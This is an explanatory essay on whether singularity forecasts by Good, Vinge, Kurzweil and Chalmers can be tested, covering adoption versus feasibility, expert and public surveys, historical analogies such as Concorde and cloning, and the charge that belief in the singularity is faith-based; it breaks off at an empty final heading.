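# Can Predictions of a Technological Singularity Be Evaluated?

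## What do singularity predictions say, and what is the objection to testing them?

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too deep for anyone to foresee. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity grows beyond every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history in the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam later reported that von Neumann thought technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" past which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Other authors turned this idea into forecasts with dates. The best known of these authors, the American inventor and Google researcher Ray Kurzweil, predicts a singularity in 2045.

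Much of the dispute over such forecasts is about whether computers will keep improving at the same rate, or whether anyone can write software that thinks. Another objection is that some of what Kurzweil predicts cannot happen unless very many people agree to connect their brains to computers, and working equipment alone does not ensure that they will. If those people also have to believe the forecast before the evidence is in, its success depends partly on its own popularity, and it becomes unclear what would count as the forecast being right or wrong. How far this objection applies depends on the prediction, because writers on the singularity predicted rather different things.

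### Three versions of the prediction

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good asked what would happen if someone built an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, including better designers, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early.

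In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, quoted Good's forecast that someone would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He thought Good had understood the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, any one of which would be enough. A computer might reach it, or a large network of computers and their users might. People might become so closely coupled to their computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. Vinge first predicted the event "within thirty years", but he knew that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making similar claims for three decades, so he added specific dates. He said he would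 be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's version differs from others in placing a horizon on prediction. He argued that once something more intelligent than people drives progress, the models people use to think about the future no longer work. He compared the change to the difference between human history and the lives of animals, and reported that science-fiction writers, who imagine the future in detail for a living, had begun to feel an opaque wall across it. He had only analogies to offer for what would happen a month or two after the event. His forecast therefore has a dated event, which somebody could in principle check, and an aftermath for which he sketched possibilities but forecast very little.

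The singularity Vinge described does not depend on popular consent. He allowed that it might be impossible. If it was possible, he expected work towards it to continue even if every government feared it, because each advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a country that forbids the advance leaves it to someone else.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He described it as the culmination of a merger between human thinking and technology. The merger would happen through billions of nanobots, robots measured in thousandths of a millimetre, which would sit in the brain's capillaries and interact with its neurons. Kurzweil predicted that the machine part of a person's intelligence would at least double in power every year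 while the biological part stayed the same, so the machine part would eventually do most of the thinking.

In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would have enough hardware to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and machines the size of a personal computer by about 2020. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, he predicted, computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out why he placed the singularity itself later. He thought the expansion of intelligence in the early 2030s would not yet be profound enough to count as the singularity. By the mid-2040s, he thought, it would be, because the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all of human intelligence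 when he wrote.

Kurzweil has kept to these dates. Anna Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, reports that his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, predicts human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. However, the criterion for 2029 has changed from the Turing test, which he used in 2005. In the sequel, as Sarosiek reads it, a system must match or surpass human cognitive capacities in every intellectual domain, which demands much more than holding a convincing conversation. According to the publisher's summary of the sequel, people will be able to connect their brains directly with AI by 2045 and enhance their intelligence a millionfold.

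Kurzweil also disagrees with Vinge about whether we can say anything about life after the singularity. He grants that the change will look like a rupture to people with unaided brains. But he points out that the growth rates stay mathematically finite, and he thinks people can reason abstractly enough to say meaningful things about what follows. He makes many such claims, so he could be wrong in far more ways than Vinge, who committed himself to little beyond a window of years for one event.

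Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially across successive technical paradigms. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, attributes this to feedback, in which engineers use the best methods of one stage to create the next, so each stage arrives sooner. A single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, improves slowly, then steeply, then hardly at all as it exhausts its potential. Inventors then shift to another method and a new S-shaped curve begins, producing the "cascade" of curves that he described in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. By his count, computing had gone through five such methods, from the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits. Across them, the computing speed that a given sum of money buys had doubled every three years between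 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He adds that people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which increases the growth rate itself. For technical progress in general, he estimated that the rate doubles every ten years. On that estimate, 25 calendar years contain a century of progress at the 2001 pace: ten years at twice that pace, ten at four times and five at eight times give 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. The same calculation over a whole century gives a little over 20,000 years of progress, the figure he quotes, though critics doubt that anyone can safely extrapolate such curves that far.

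### Feasibility, acceptance and adoption

An exponential curve for computing power is a forecast of what engineers will be able to make, but not of what people will do with it. A technology is technically feasible if someone can build it and make it work, whether or not people use it. Mass acceptance is the willingness of large numbers of people to use a technology, pay for it or permit it. Adoption is actual use, which depends on that willingness but also on price, law, habit and institutions.

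The electric car illustrates the difference between feasibility, mass acceptance and adoption. Engineers showed it was feasible when they built one that could get a driver to work and back on a single charge. If most residents of a town would gladly drive one and don't mind chargers along the pavement, electric cars have mass acceptance there. Yet hardly anyone may own one, because the cars cost too much or because people live in flats with nowhere to charge them. In another town, adoption could rise even though people still dislike electric cars, because the government has stopped the sale of petrol cars and the only taxi firm has bought an electric fleet.

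Kurzweil recognizes that a working device is not enough for success. In the 2005 book, he recalls realizing as an inventor in the 1970s that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, not because the research department can't get them to work. He writes that the World Wide Web went from inception to mass adoption within a decade, and by mass adoption he means use by a quarter of the population in advanced countries. He offered that figure for new paradigms such as the Web, but a forecaster could also apply it to the merger. The prediction would then be that by 2045 a quarter of the people in advanced countries will have a working link between their brains and an AI system. A survey could settle whether this demanding prediction had come true.

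### What reviewers object to

Kurzweil's 2005 book says little about human factors, although sociology, psychology and politics affect which technologies spread and how fast. His long chapter answering critics covers government regulation and the slowness of social institutions in about three of the book's roughly six hundred pages, though an earlier chapter on the dangers of new technology says more about regulation. This can be seen as a choice of scope, but it is an odd one for a book that forecasts what people will do to their own brains.

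*The many and the singularity*, John Hawkins's review of the sequel in the British socialist newspaper *Morning Star*, makes a sharper complaint. Its introductory line describes him as marvelling at the "blithe dismissal of people as a passive mass". The review itself mostly asks who the singularity is for and who will be in charge of production. Hawkins pictures elites who merge with machines at weekends while the have-nots put up with it. His complaint is about power, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the singularity needs popular support, because a passive mass does not have to believe anything. He also admits to an uncanny feeling that Kurzweil may be right and that nobody can do anything about it. If that is true, mass acceptance is irrelevant to the forecast.

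In The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, Sam Kean comes closer to treating acceptance as a separate question. Kurzweil proposes to link brains to computers by "noninvasive" means, such as injecting billions of nanobots into the bloodstream, and Kean remarks that the two of them must define the word differently. He then grants, for the sake of argument, that people would willingly do this, and asks whether the link would work at all, since Kurzweil himself admits that AI systems process information in ways quite alien to human thought. Kean notes with some disbelief that people are supposed to have overcome "all our ignorance and all our squeamishness" by the late 2030s. Ignorance is an obstacle to feasibility and squeamishness to acceptance, so overcoming one would not remove the other.

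Most of Kean's doubts are about feasibility. Tomatoes take time to grow no matter how fast the farmer's data moves, and someone has to test a new drug on living creatures no matter how good it looks on a computer. In one example, though, the technology works perfectly and people still turn it down. Kurzweil wonders whether anyone will bother to climb Mount Everest once virtual reality can supply the view and the wind. Kean answers that people will keep climbing it because they go for the danger and difficulty.

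Other critics object to the tone. Sarosiek says the sequel uses the language of salvation and destiny, and calls the result "a secular eschatology". She cites a heading saying that diligent people will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine extends life faster than people age, by around 2030. She also describes a dialogue in which a sceptic named Cassandra asks Kurzweil whether he expects machines to exceed all human capabilities by 2029, and he replies "Correct". She argues that the law of accelerating returns has turned from a description of the past into "a doctrine of faith". Kean observes, more lightly, that Kurzweil always capitalises the Singularity, as one would the Rapture.

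When Sarosiek writes of faith, she means Kurzweil's own confidence in 2029 and 2045, which she thinks goes beyond his evidence. She also thinks that he overlooks social constraints, and the word "diligent" in that heading does make the outcome depend on what people choose to do. But Kurzweil's overconfidence does not mean that the technology can succeed only if the public believes in it.

### The objection as an argument

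None of these reviewers sets out the argument about acceptance and belief from beginning to end. Put together from their complaints, and filled in where they leave gaps, it runs roughly like this:

1. The predicted future cannot come about unless masses of people accept the technology.
2. They have to accept it before anyone can prove that it will do what its promoters promise, so their acceptance requires faith.
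3. Whether the predicted future comes about therefore depends partly on whether people believe the forecast.
4. So nobody can evaluate the forecast.

The conclusion does not follow without further argument. Suppose a town council forecasts that half of the town's cars will be electric by 2035. That can happen only if many residents accept electric cars. Early buyers will have to buy on trust, before they know how long the batteries last, and some will buy because the forecast has persuaded them that chargers are coming. All of the objection's points about acceptance, faith and belief apply to this forecast, yet anyone can check it in 2035 by counting the cars.

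The conclusion needs another premise. One candidate is that a singularity, unlike a count of cars, has no agreed sign that it has happened. That may well be true of some versions, and Kurzweil's definition, which refers to an irreversible transformation of human life, raises this concern. But the problem would then be vagueness, which would be just as serious in a weather forecast, and the argument would no longer depend on acceptance or faith.

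Another candidate is that a forecaster deserves no credit for a success that the forecast itself helped to produce. This has some merit, but it concerns whether the forecaster understood the world well enough to be trusted next time, not whether the forecast came true. If the council's announcement led to a third of the car sales, we could count the cars in 2035 just as easily, but it would be harder to tell how good the council is at forecasting.

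The premises can also fail separately. The claim that the future requires mass acceptance looks strongest for Kurzweil's merger, which takes place inside people's heads. It looks weak for Good's intelligence explosion, which requires only that somebody builds the first ultraintelligent machine. Vinge denied that public reluctance would stop it. Even Kurzweil's own milestone for 2029 concerns what a machine can do, which a machine could reach without anyone getting an implant.

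The claim about faith depends on whether acceptance comes before evidence. People may wait to see how their neighbours fare, in which case much of the evidence comes before most of the acceptance. People can also act before there is proof without acting on faith. For example, a patient who volunteers for an early trial of a neural implant usually has some results to rely on.

Finally, people can trust a product without believing a forecast. The same patient may accept the implant because she trusts her surgeon, and may never have heard of the forecast for 2045. The outcome could still depend on belief in the forecast, even if mass acceptance were unnecessary, because a small number of investors and engineers who take Kurzweil's dates seriously might do more to bring the machines about than millions of willing customers.

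## How much of the prediction depends on people accepting the technology?

Whether a predicted singularity needs mass acceptance depends on what the prediction says will happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, separates three stages that forecasters of advanced AI often treat as one. At the capability stage, a system with the predicted ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. At the deployment stage, the ability is part of widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security are large enough to measure. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

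Good's ultraintelligent machine and Kurzweil's milestone for 2029 are predictions about capability, and either could come true in a single building. The merger is a prediction about deployment, and the singularity, as Kurzweil defines it, belongs to the last stage, the transformation of society. The stages need not happen in order, though. Sarma and colleagues note that a dangerous capability can have serious consequences before many people use the system, so even that transformation might not need the public's cooperation.

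### The merger and the brain chip

In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about a computer chip in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports that 56% thought widespread use of such chips would be a bad idea for society and 13% thought it would be a good idea. Asked whether they would want a chip themselves, 78% said probably or definitely not, and 20% said they would.

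These figures are less damaging to Kurzweil's prediction than they look. If the merger requires a quarter of the people in advanced countries, the threshold he used for mass adoption of the Web, then 20% is most of the way there, and the prediction could still be true if the other three-quarters never accepted the technology. Some of the reluctance was also about surgery. About half of Pew's respondents said the chip would be more acceptable if it could be implanted without an operation, and Kurzweil's injected nanobots would meet that condition if they worked. On the other hand, saying yes to a hypothetical chip doesn't commit anyone to getting one, and some of the 20% would presumably change their minds on hearing the price or the risk of infection.

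A poll taken in 2021 is also weak evidence about opinion in 2045, because opinion can change quickly once a technology works. In 1969, most Americans told the Harris polling firm that making babies by in vitro fertilisation was against God's will. In 1978, the year the first such baby was born, a majority told Gallup they approved. Opinion about brain chips may change in the same way, but so far the chips are a treatment for a few patients. By September 2025, Neuralink had implanted its device in twelve people, all of them severely paralysed. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve of deaf people, took nearly four decades after their first approval in the United States to reach about a million devices worldwide. Giving brain chips to a quarter of the people in advanced countries would mean implanting them in roughly 300 million people, most of them healthy.

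Vinge described a gentler route to the same end, which he called "intelligence amplification". He argued that every improvement in people's ability to get information and pass it on adds to their natural intelligence. He thought that in 1993 someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. Among other projects, he proposed portable devices that would connect people to computers and networks. Billions of people have since bought smartphones without first having to accept the idea of merging with a machine. If a phone counts as part of its owner's mind, most people accepted the technology years ago. But smartphones do not fulfil Kurzweil's prediction of machines among the neurons.

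### An intelligence explosion inside a laboratory

Good's version of the prediction doesn't depend on how the public feels about brain chips. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described a path on which AI systems first speed up human researchers, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally carry out whole research cycles alone. None of these steps requires customers to agree to anything. All but two of the researchers were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it were the natural consequence of this path.

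AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, put a similar argument to many more people. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Respondents were more cautious about the timing. They gave a 20% chance to a dramatic increase in the pace of technology within two years of machines surpassing people at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years.

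An intelligence explosion would need money and chips even if consumers never adopted the technology. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing used to train the leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Even at fourfold, five more years would multiply it by about a thousand. Most of the money for this growth has so far come from investors and from large companies that earn it from other businesses. Mass acceptance would help by bringing in revenue from customers, though a determined government could do without it. Chips are a narrower bottleneck because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. The United States has also restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

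Data centres also need land and electricity, and therefore the consent of people who live nearby. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $64 billion worth of data centres that residents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Some of those residents presumably use chatbots, so they accept AI as a product even though they oppose data centres near their homes.

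Governments could refuse much more. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating AI development or slowing it down. Because the poll grouped these options, someone who wanted only a safety label could say yes. Still, a hostile majority could elect legislators who forbid the work, and developers paused some training in 2026. An intelligence explosion does not require public approval, but strong enough opposition might prevent one.

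### Vinge's case that refusal is futile

Vinge did not think the prediction depended on people accepting the technology, because he expected rivals to seize any advantage that a country gave up. He also argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able, so competition among people would favour the more dangerous design. On this view, competition leads to acceptance, as when a firm that dislikes AI adopts it because a rival has done so. People might adopt brain chips for the same reason. Most of Pew's respondents expected that people would feel pressure to get one if they became common.

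This is the best reply to the objection because it could hold even if people were unwilling to accept the technology. But it works only if somebody stands to gain more from the technology than they would lose, and if those who refuse it cannot stop them. Some past technologies met both conditions and some met neither.

Supersonic passenger flight was feasible. Concorde, which British and French manufacturers built with public money, first flew in 1969 and carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Only fourteen entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since. This is partly because some people would not accept sonic booms. In 1964, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military aircraft make more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months to test how residents would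 react. By the end, about a quarter said they could not learn to live with eight booms a day. Although most thought they could, the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973.

Cost did at least as much damage. Concorde burned about as much fuel as a Boeing 747 but carried a quarter as many people. The American airlines Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, three months before the ban took effect, and Pan Am complained of its short range, small payload and high running costs. Refusal and cost are hard to separate completely, because the airlines could see the ban coming, and an aircraft that may fly supersonically only over oceans has fewer routes on which to earn back its price. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. If other countries' regulators do the same and still nobody runs a supersonic airline, cost will look like the better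 explanation.

Human reproductive cloning is absent in large part because people have rejected it. Price is a minor obstacle, since a fertility clinic already has much of the equipment. After Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries outlawed cloning people, and in 2001 Gallup found that 88% of Americans considered it morally wrong.

But nobody has shown that cloning a person works. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 reconstructed eggs. In 2018, Chinese scientists announced the first macaques cloned by the same method, having put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants. A similar rate in humans would mean many failed pregnancies for each child, which is one reason people refuse to try. This refusal has kept anyone from finding out for almost thirty years whether human cloning is feasible, so cloning is not quite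 an example of a feasible technology that the world turned down. The example also does little to weaken Vinge's argument, because a cloned child gives no army or company an advantage over its rivals.

Weapons are a fairer test, and the results are mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme, as Vinge would have predicted. But while President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, only nine have them today. Many others could have built a bomb, but treaties, inspections, scarce materials and the protection of allies dissuaded them. Advanced AI chips are also scarce, so governments could count and inspect them.

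The comparison is only partly encouraging for anyone who hopes to stop an intelligence explosion, because a single builder would be enough to start one. Refusal is much better at delaying a technology than at preventing it permanently, but a delay can be enough to make a dated forecast wrong. If governments held up the work for twenty years, Vinge could still say that they had failed to prevent the singularity, but he would have missed his window, which closes in 2030.

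### How fast a working technology spreads

Vinge's argument concerns whether anyone will build the machine. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask how soon such a machine would change anything outside the laboratory. They separate inventing AI methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption and diffusion across an economy. Methods may improve in months. Products take longer because developers have to find out where the methods fail in practice. Diffusion is slower still because it is limited by how fast people, organisations and institutions can change their habits and rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades.

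Part of their case for slow adoption rests on uses in which mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a tool from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases. Experiences like that give hospitals good reason to adopt such tools slowly and regulators good reason to make them do so. The other part of their case is the history of electricity in factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their staff. Sarma and colleagues estimate that gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the sector first adopted electricity.

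These obstacles remain even when people want the technology. The hospital would welcome a tool that catches sepsis, and the factory owner had already bought the motor. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, reviewers who say that the singularity depends on mass acceptance have missed larger obstacles, because people could accept AI enthusiastically and still wait a generation for it to transform their work.

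Sarma and colleagues reply that electricity may be a poor guide, because developers can distribute software almost instantly over the internet, whereas electric motors had to travel by rail. They add that sufficiently capable systems might help to arrange their own deployment. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a related argument. He argues that present systems take a lot of work to fit into a company, but that a more capable one would behave like a new remote employee, who reads the documents, joins the calls and starts work, so the company would not have to redesign anything. That is plausible for office work but less so for the sepsis tool, where the delay comes from the need to check results on patients. An AI "employee" would need the same checks.

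A harder objection for Narayanan and Kapoor is that, even if hospitals and factories adopt AI slowly, an AI company that automates its own research has few institutions to wait for. It develops the system, uses it and, in most places, regulates its own internal use. Slow adoption would then delay the transformation of society but not the capability, which is what Good predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could get very far this way, because much of what a system needs to learn comes only from use in the world. But they cannot infer this from the history of electrification, because electric motors did not design better electric motors.

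Current figures offer some support to each side. According to Sarma and colleagues, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022. By October 2025, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users, though a user can be someone who asks one question a week. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but the technology assisted with only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Companies have adopted AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, about 10% of firms said in September 2025 that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the share was roughly 18% by the turn of the year. Most of that increase came from the change of wording, though the share has risen since.

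Using a chatbot is also weak evidence of what else a person would accept. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a poll of 1,770 American adults that YouGov conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025. Among people who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. In the whole sample, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that people would lose control of it. Many respondents must have found chatbots helpful while also thinking these outcomes likely. Their acceptance of a tool that drafts emails is no evidence that they would accept one in the brain or in charge of the government. People may also use a technology because they have to, as schools did with remote teaching in 2020, without having come to prefer it.

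### What the AI Impacts surveys measure

We could estimate the delay that acceptance, law and habit cause by comparing when experts expect machines to be able to do all human work with when they expect machines to be doing it. The AI Impacts surveys seem to provide both dates. Respondents give dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and for "full automation of labour", which covers all occupations. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) explains that almost all the questions stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, so readers can compare those editions. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each.

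| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, whose 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents. Those for December 2024 come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio about the latest edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. That edition had 1,580 respondents, about a tenth of the researchers invited. It probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite.

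Sarma and colleagues assign the two dates to different stages. They write that full automation of labour "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If so, the experts surveyed in 2023 expected a delay of almost seventy years between building a machine that can do everything and using it to automate all labour. That would support the view that acceptance is the main obstacle.

The questionnaire does not support this reading. Both definitions, which Grace and colleagues print, contain the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". An occupation counts as fully automatable when machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone builds or buys them. Both definitions also exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, which removes the clearest cases in which people might refuse a machine that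 works. According to the RAND report, language models generated most of its prose under human direction and review, which may or may not explain the misreading.

The gap between respondents' forecasts for tasks and for occupations is puzzling. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do the work of almost every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the difference. The wording may explain part of it. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led them to give later dates.

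Other results in the survey confirm how much the form of a question matters. Respondents put a 50% chance of machine intelligence 17 years away when asked to name the year, but 34 years away when asked to give probabilities for fixed years. The date for occupations moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in a single year. The shift towards earlier dates since 2022 appears in both columns and is probably real, since ChatGPT came out in between. But the gap between the columns ranges from 56 to 104 years across four editions, which is too unstable to measure the delay caused specifically by human reluctance, even if the questions had asked about it.

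The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asks experts directly about adoption in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Portfolio reports that the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median estimate among the public was 10%.

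## Is belief in the singularity a matter of faith?

The objection is that people must accept the technology before anyone can prove that it works, which takes faith. "Faith" can mean several things here. It can mean believing something without adequate evidence. It can mean committing to a plan without knowing whether it will work, as a founder does when she mortgages her house to start a company. It can also mean believing something that resembles a religious story, ending in eternal life. A person can have faith in one of these senses without the others. The founder may think she will probably fail, and someone may be sure for no reason that it will rain next Thursday without that belief being religious.

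### The charge of fideism

In 2012, the philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord, with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, argued that people who believe in the singularity are fideists, meaning that they hold the belief on faith, without adequate argument or observation. They addressed only the prediction that machines will become far more intelligent than people, as in Good's intelligence explosion, but not the hope of living on outside the body.

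"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" treats the singularity as one of a class of events that are weighty, unseen and far away in time, with the miracles of Christianity as the main examples. According to the paper, a rationalist will believe in a miracle if it follows by valid steps from premises that are certain or nearly so, and an empiricist will believe in it if observations support it. The paper grades arguments on a scale from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm and holds that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. It concludes that the case for the singularity meets neither the rationalist's standard nor the empiricist's.

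They did not conclude that the singularity won't happen, since people can believe something for bad reasons and still be right.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The best-known attempt to give the singularity a proper argument, and one that Bringsjord and his colleagues criticized, comes from the Australian philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, and greater-than-human AI is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

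1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be greater-than-human AI soon after.
3. If there is greater-than-human AI, there will be superintelligence soon after.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead. If the public rejected the technology and kept it from being developed, that would also be a defeater. Chalmers therefore leaves open whether people will permit a singularity, and argues about what would happen if they did.

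Chalmers's main reason for expecting human-level AI is that engineers could copy the brain. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that engineers will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behaviour. The result would be human-level AI. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that a computer could do this, because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no computation can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses those processes too. The philosopher John Searle objects that a perfect simulation might understand nothing. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

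In 2012, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries in a second article with the same main title, *The Singularity*. He also argues there that because evolution produced intelligence, people should be able to produce it by a similar artificial process. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that evolution might almost never produce intelligence. Anyone who wonders about the odds must live on a planet where it did, so our existence is poor evidence that it was likely. For this reason, Chalmers gave the argument from evolution a secondary role.

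To get from human-level AI to something better, Chalmers relies on "extendible" methods, which engineers can keep improving after those methods reach human level. A small improvement is enough. But a faithful copy of a brain would be no smarter than the original, so engineers who reached human level by copying a brain would still have to learn how to improve the copy.

Chalmers's argument for superintelligence relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the increases might shrink. If each new machine gains half as much as the last, say 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, the total gain will never exceed 20. Chalmers answered that he had defined the steps so that none falls below some fixed minimum, but he acknowledges that critics can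 still question whether each machine would be able to build a successor that much better. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers and Bostrom have not given enough support for their assumptions about growth. These assumptions are the weakest part of the argument, because in many fields of human research each advance takes more work than the one before, and the same may be true of AI design.

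The uncertainty also compounds. Someone who gives each of the three steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, should give superintelligence a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, chance, and less once she allows for defeaters. She is not relying on faith, because she can explain where the 51% comes from and what would change it.

### Is an uncertain premise an article of faith?

Bringsjord and his colleagues attacked the premise that there will be human-level AI by showing that the premise isn't certain. Nobody can rule out with certainty that human minds are more powerful than any ordinary computer (able, for example, to complete infinitely many steps of a calculation) and that AI engineers have only ordinary computers and computational methods. If both are true, no AI could ever match a person.

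The futurist writer Michael Anissimov replied that there is little reason to believe the first supposition. He said most cognitive scientists think of the mind as a collection of procedures that a computer could in principle run. He attributed the opposite view to a wish to see people as special, and compared it with belief in an immaterial soul. The comparison is a little unfair, since a view can have a disreputable history and still be right, but he is right that a mere possibility is a weak objection.

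Bringsjord also argued, in his commentary on Chalmers, that ordinary computers can never create anything more powerful than an ordinary computer, so they can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers answered that if people are computers in this sense, so are mice, yet Einstein was enormously more intelligent than a mouse, and intelligence may extend just as far above Einstein's. If people are more than computers, natural processes make them so, and engineers might be able to use them.

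Vinge's printed reply was more general. He thought pure rationalism was of little use outside mathematics. Scientists, he said, do better by combining reasoning with experiments that disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible, but people who think about future technology can rarely run such experiments. They have to consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks that suggest which one is coming true. This seems to be how reasonable people think about the future. Hardly anyone is certain there will be a recession within ten years, but an economist can expect one without relying on faith.

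The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* describes a fideist as someone who holds that faith is independent of reason, or even opposed to it. Someone who gives a bad argument does not fit this description, because she is still trying to reason. Kurzweil's curves may be a poor guide to 2045, but he offers them as evidence. A believer who kept that date whatever the curves showed would fit the description. Sceptics sometimes skip the argument too. Chalmers counted seven outright sceptics among his commentators, and by his account only three of them engaged with his arguments in detail.

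The charge of faith applies much more to the dates. When critics said the brain might be too complex to copy, Chalmers allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual cells well, another century for the rest of the brain's structure, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these estimates were not science. In 2010, he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. So we could accept every step of his argument and still have no reason to expect a singularity by 2045.

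### What has changed since 2012

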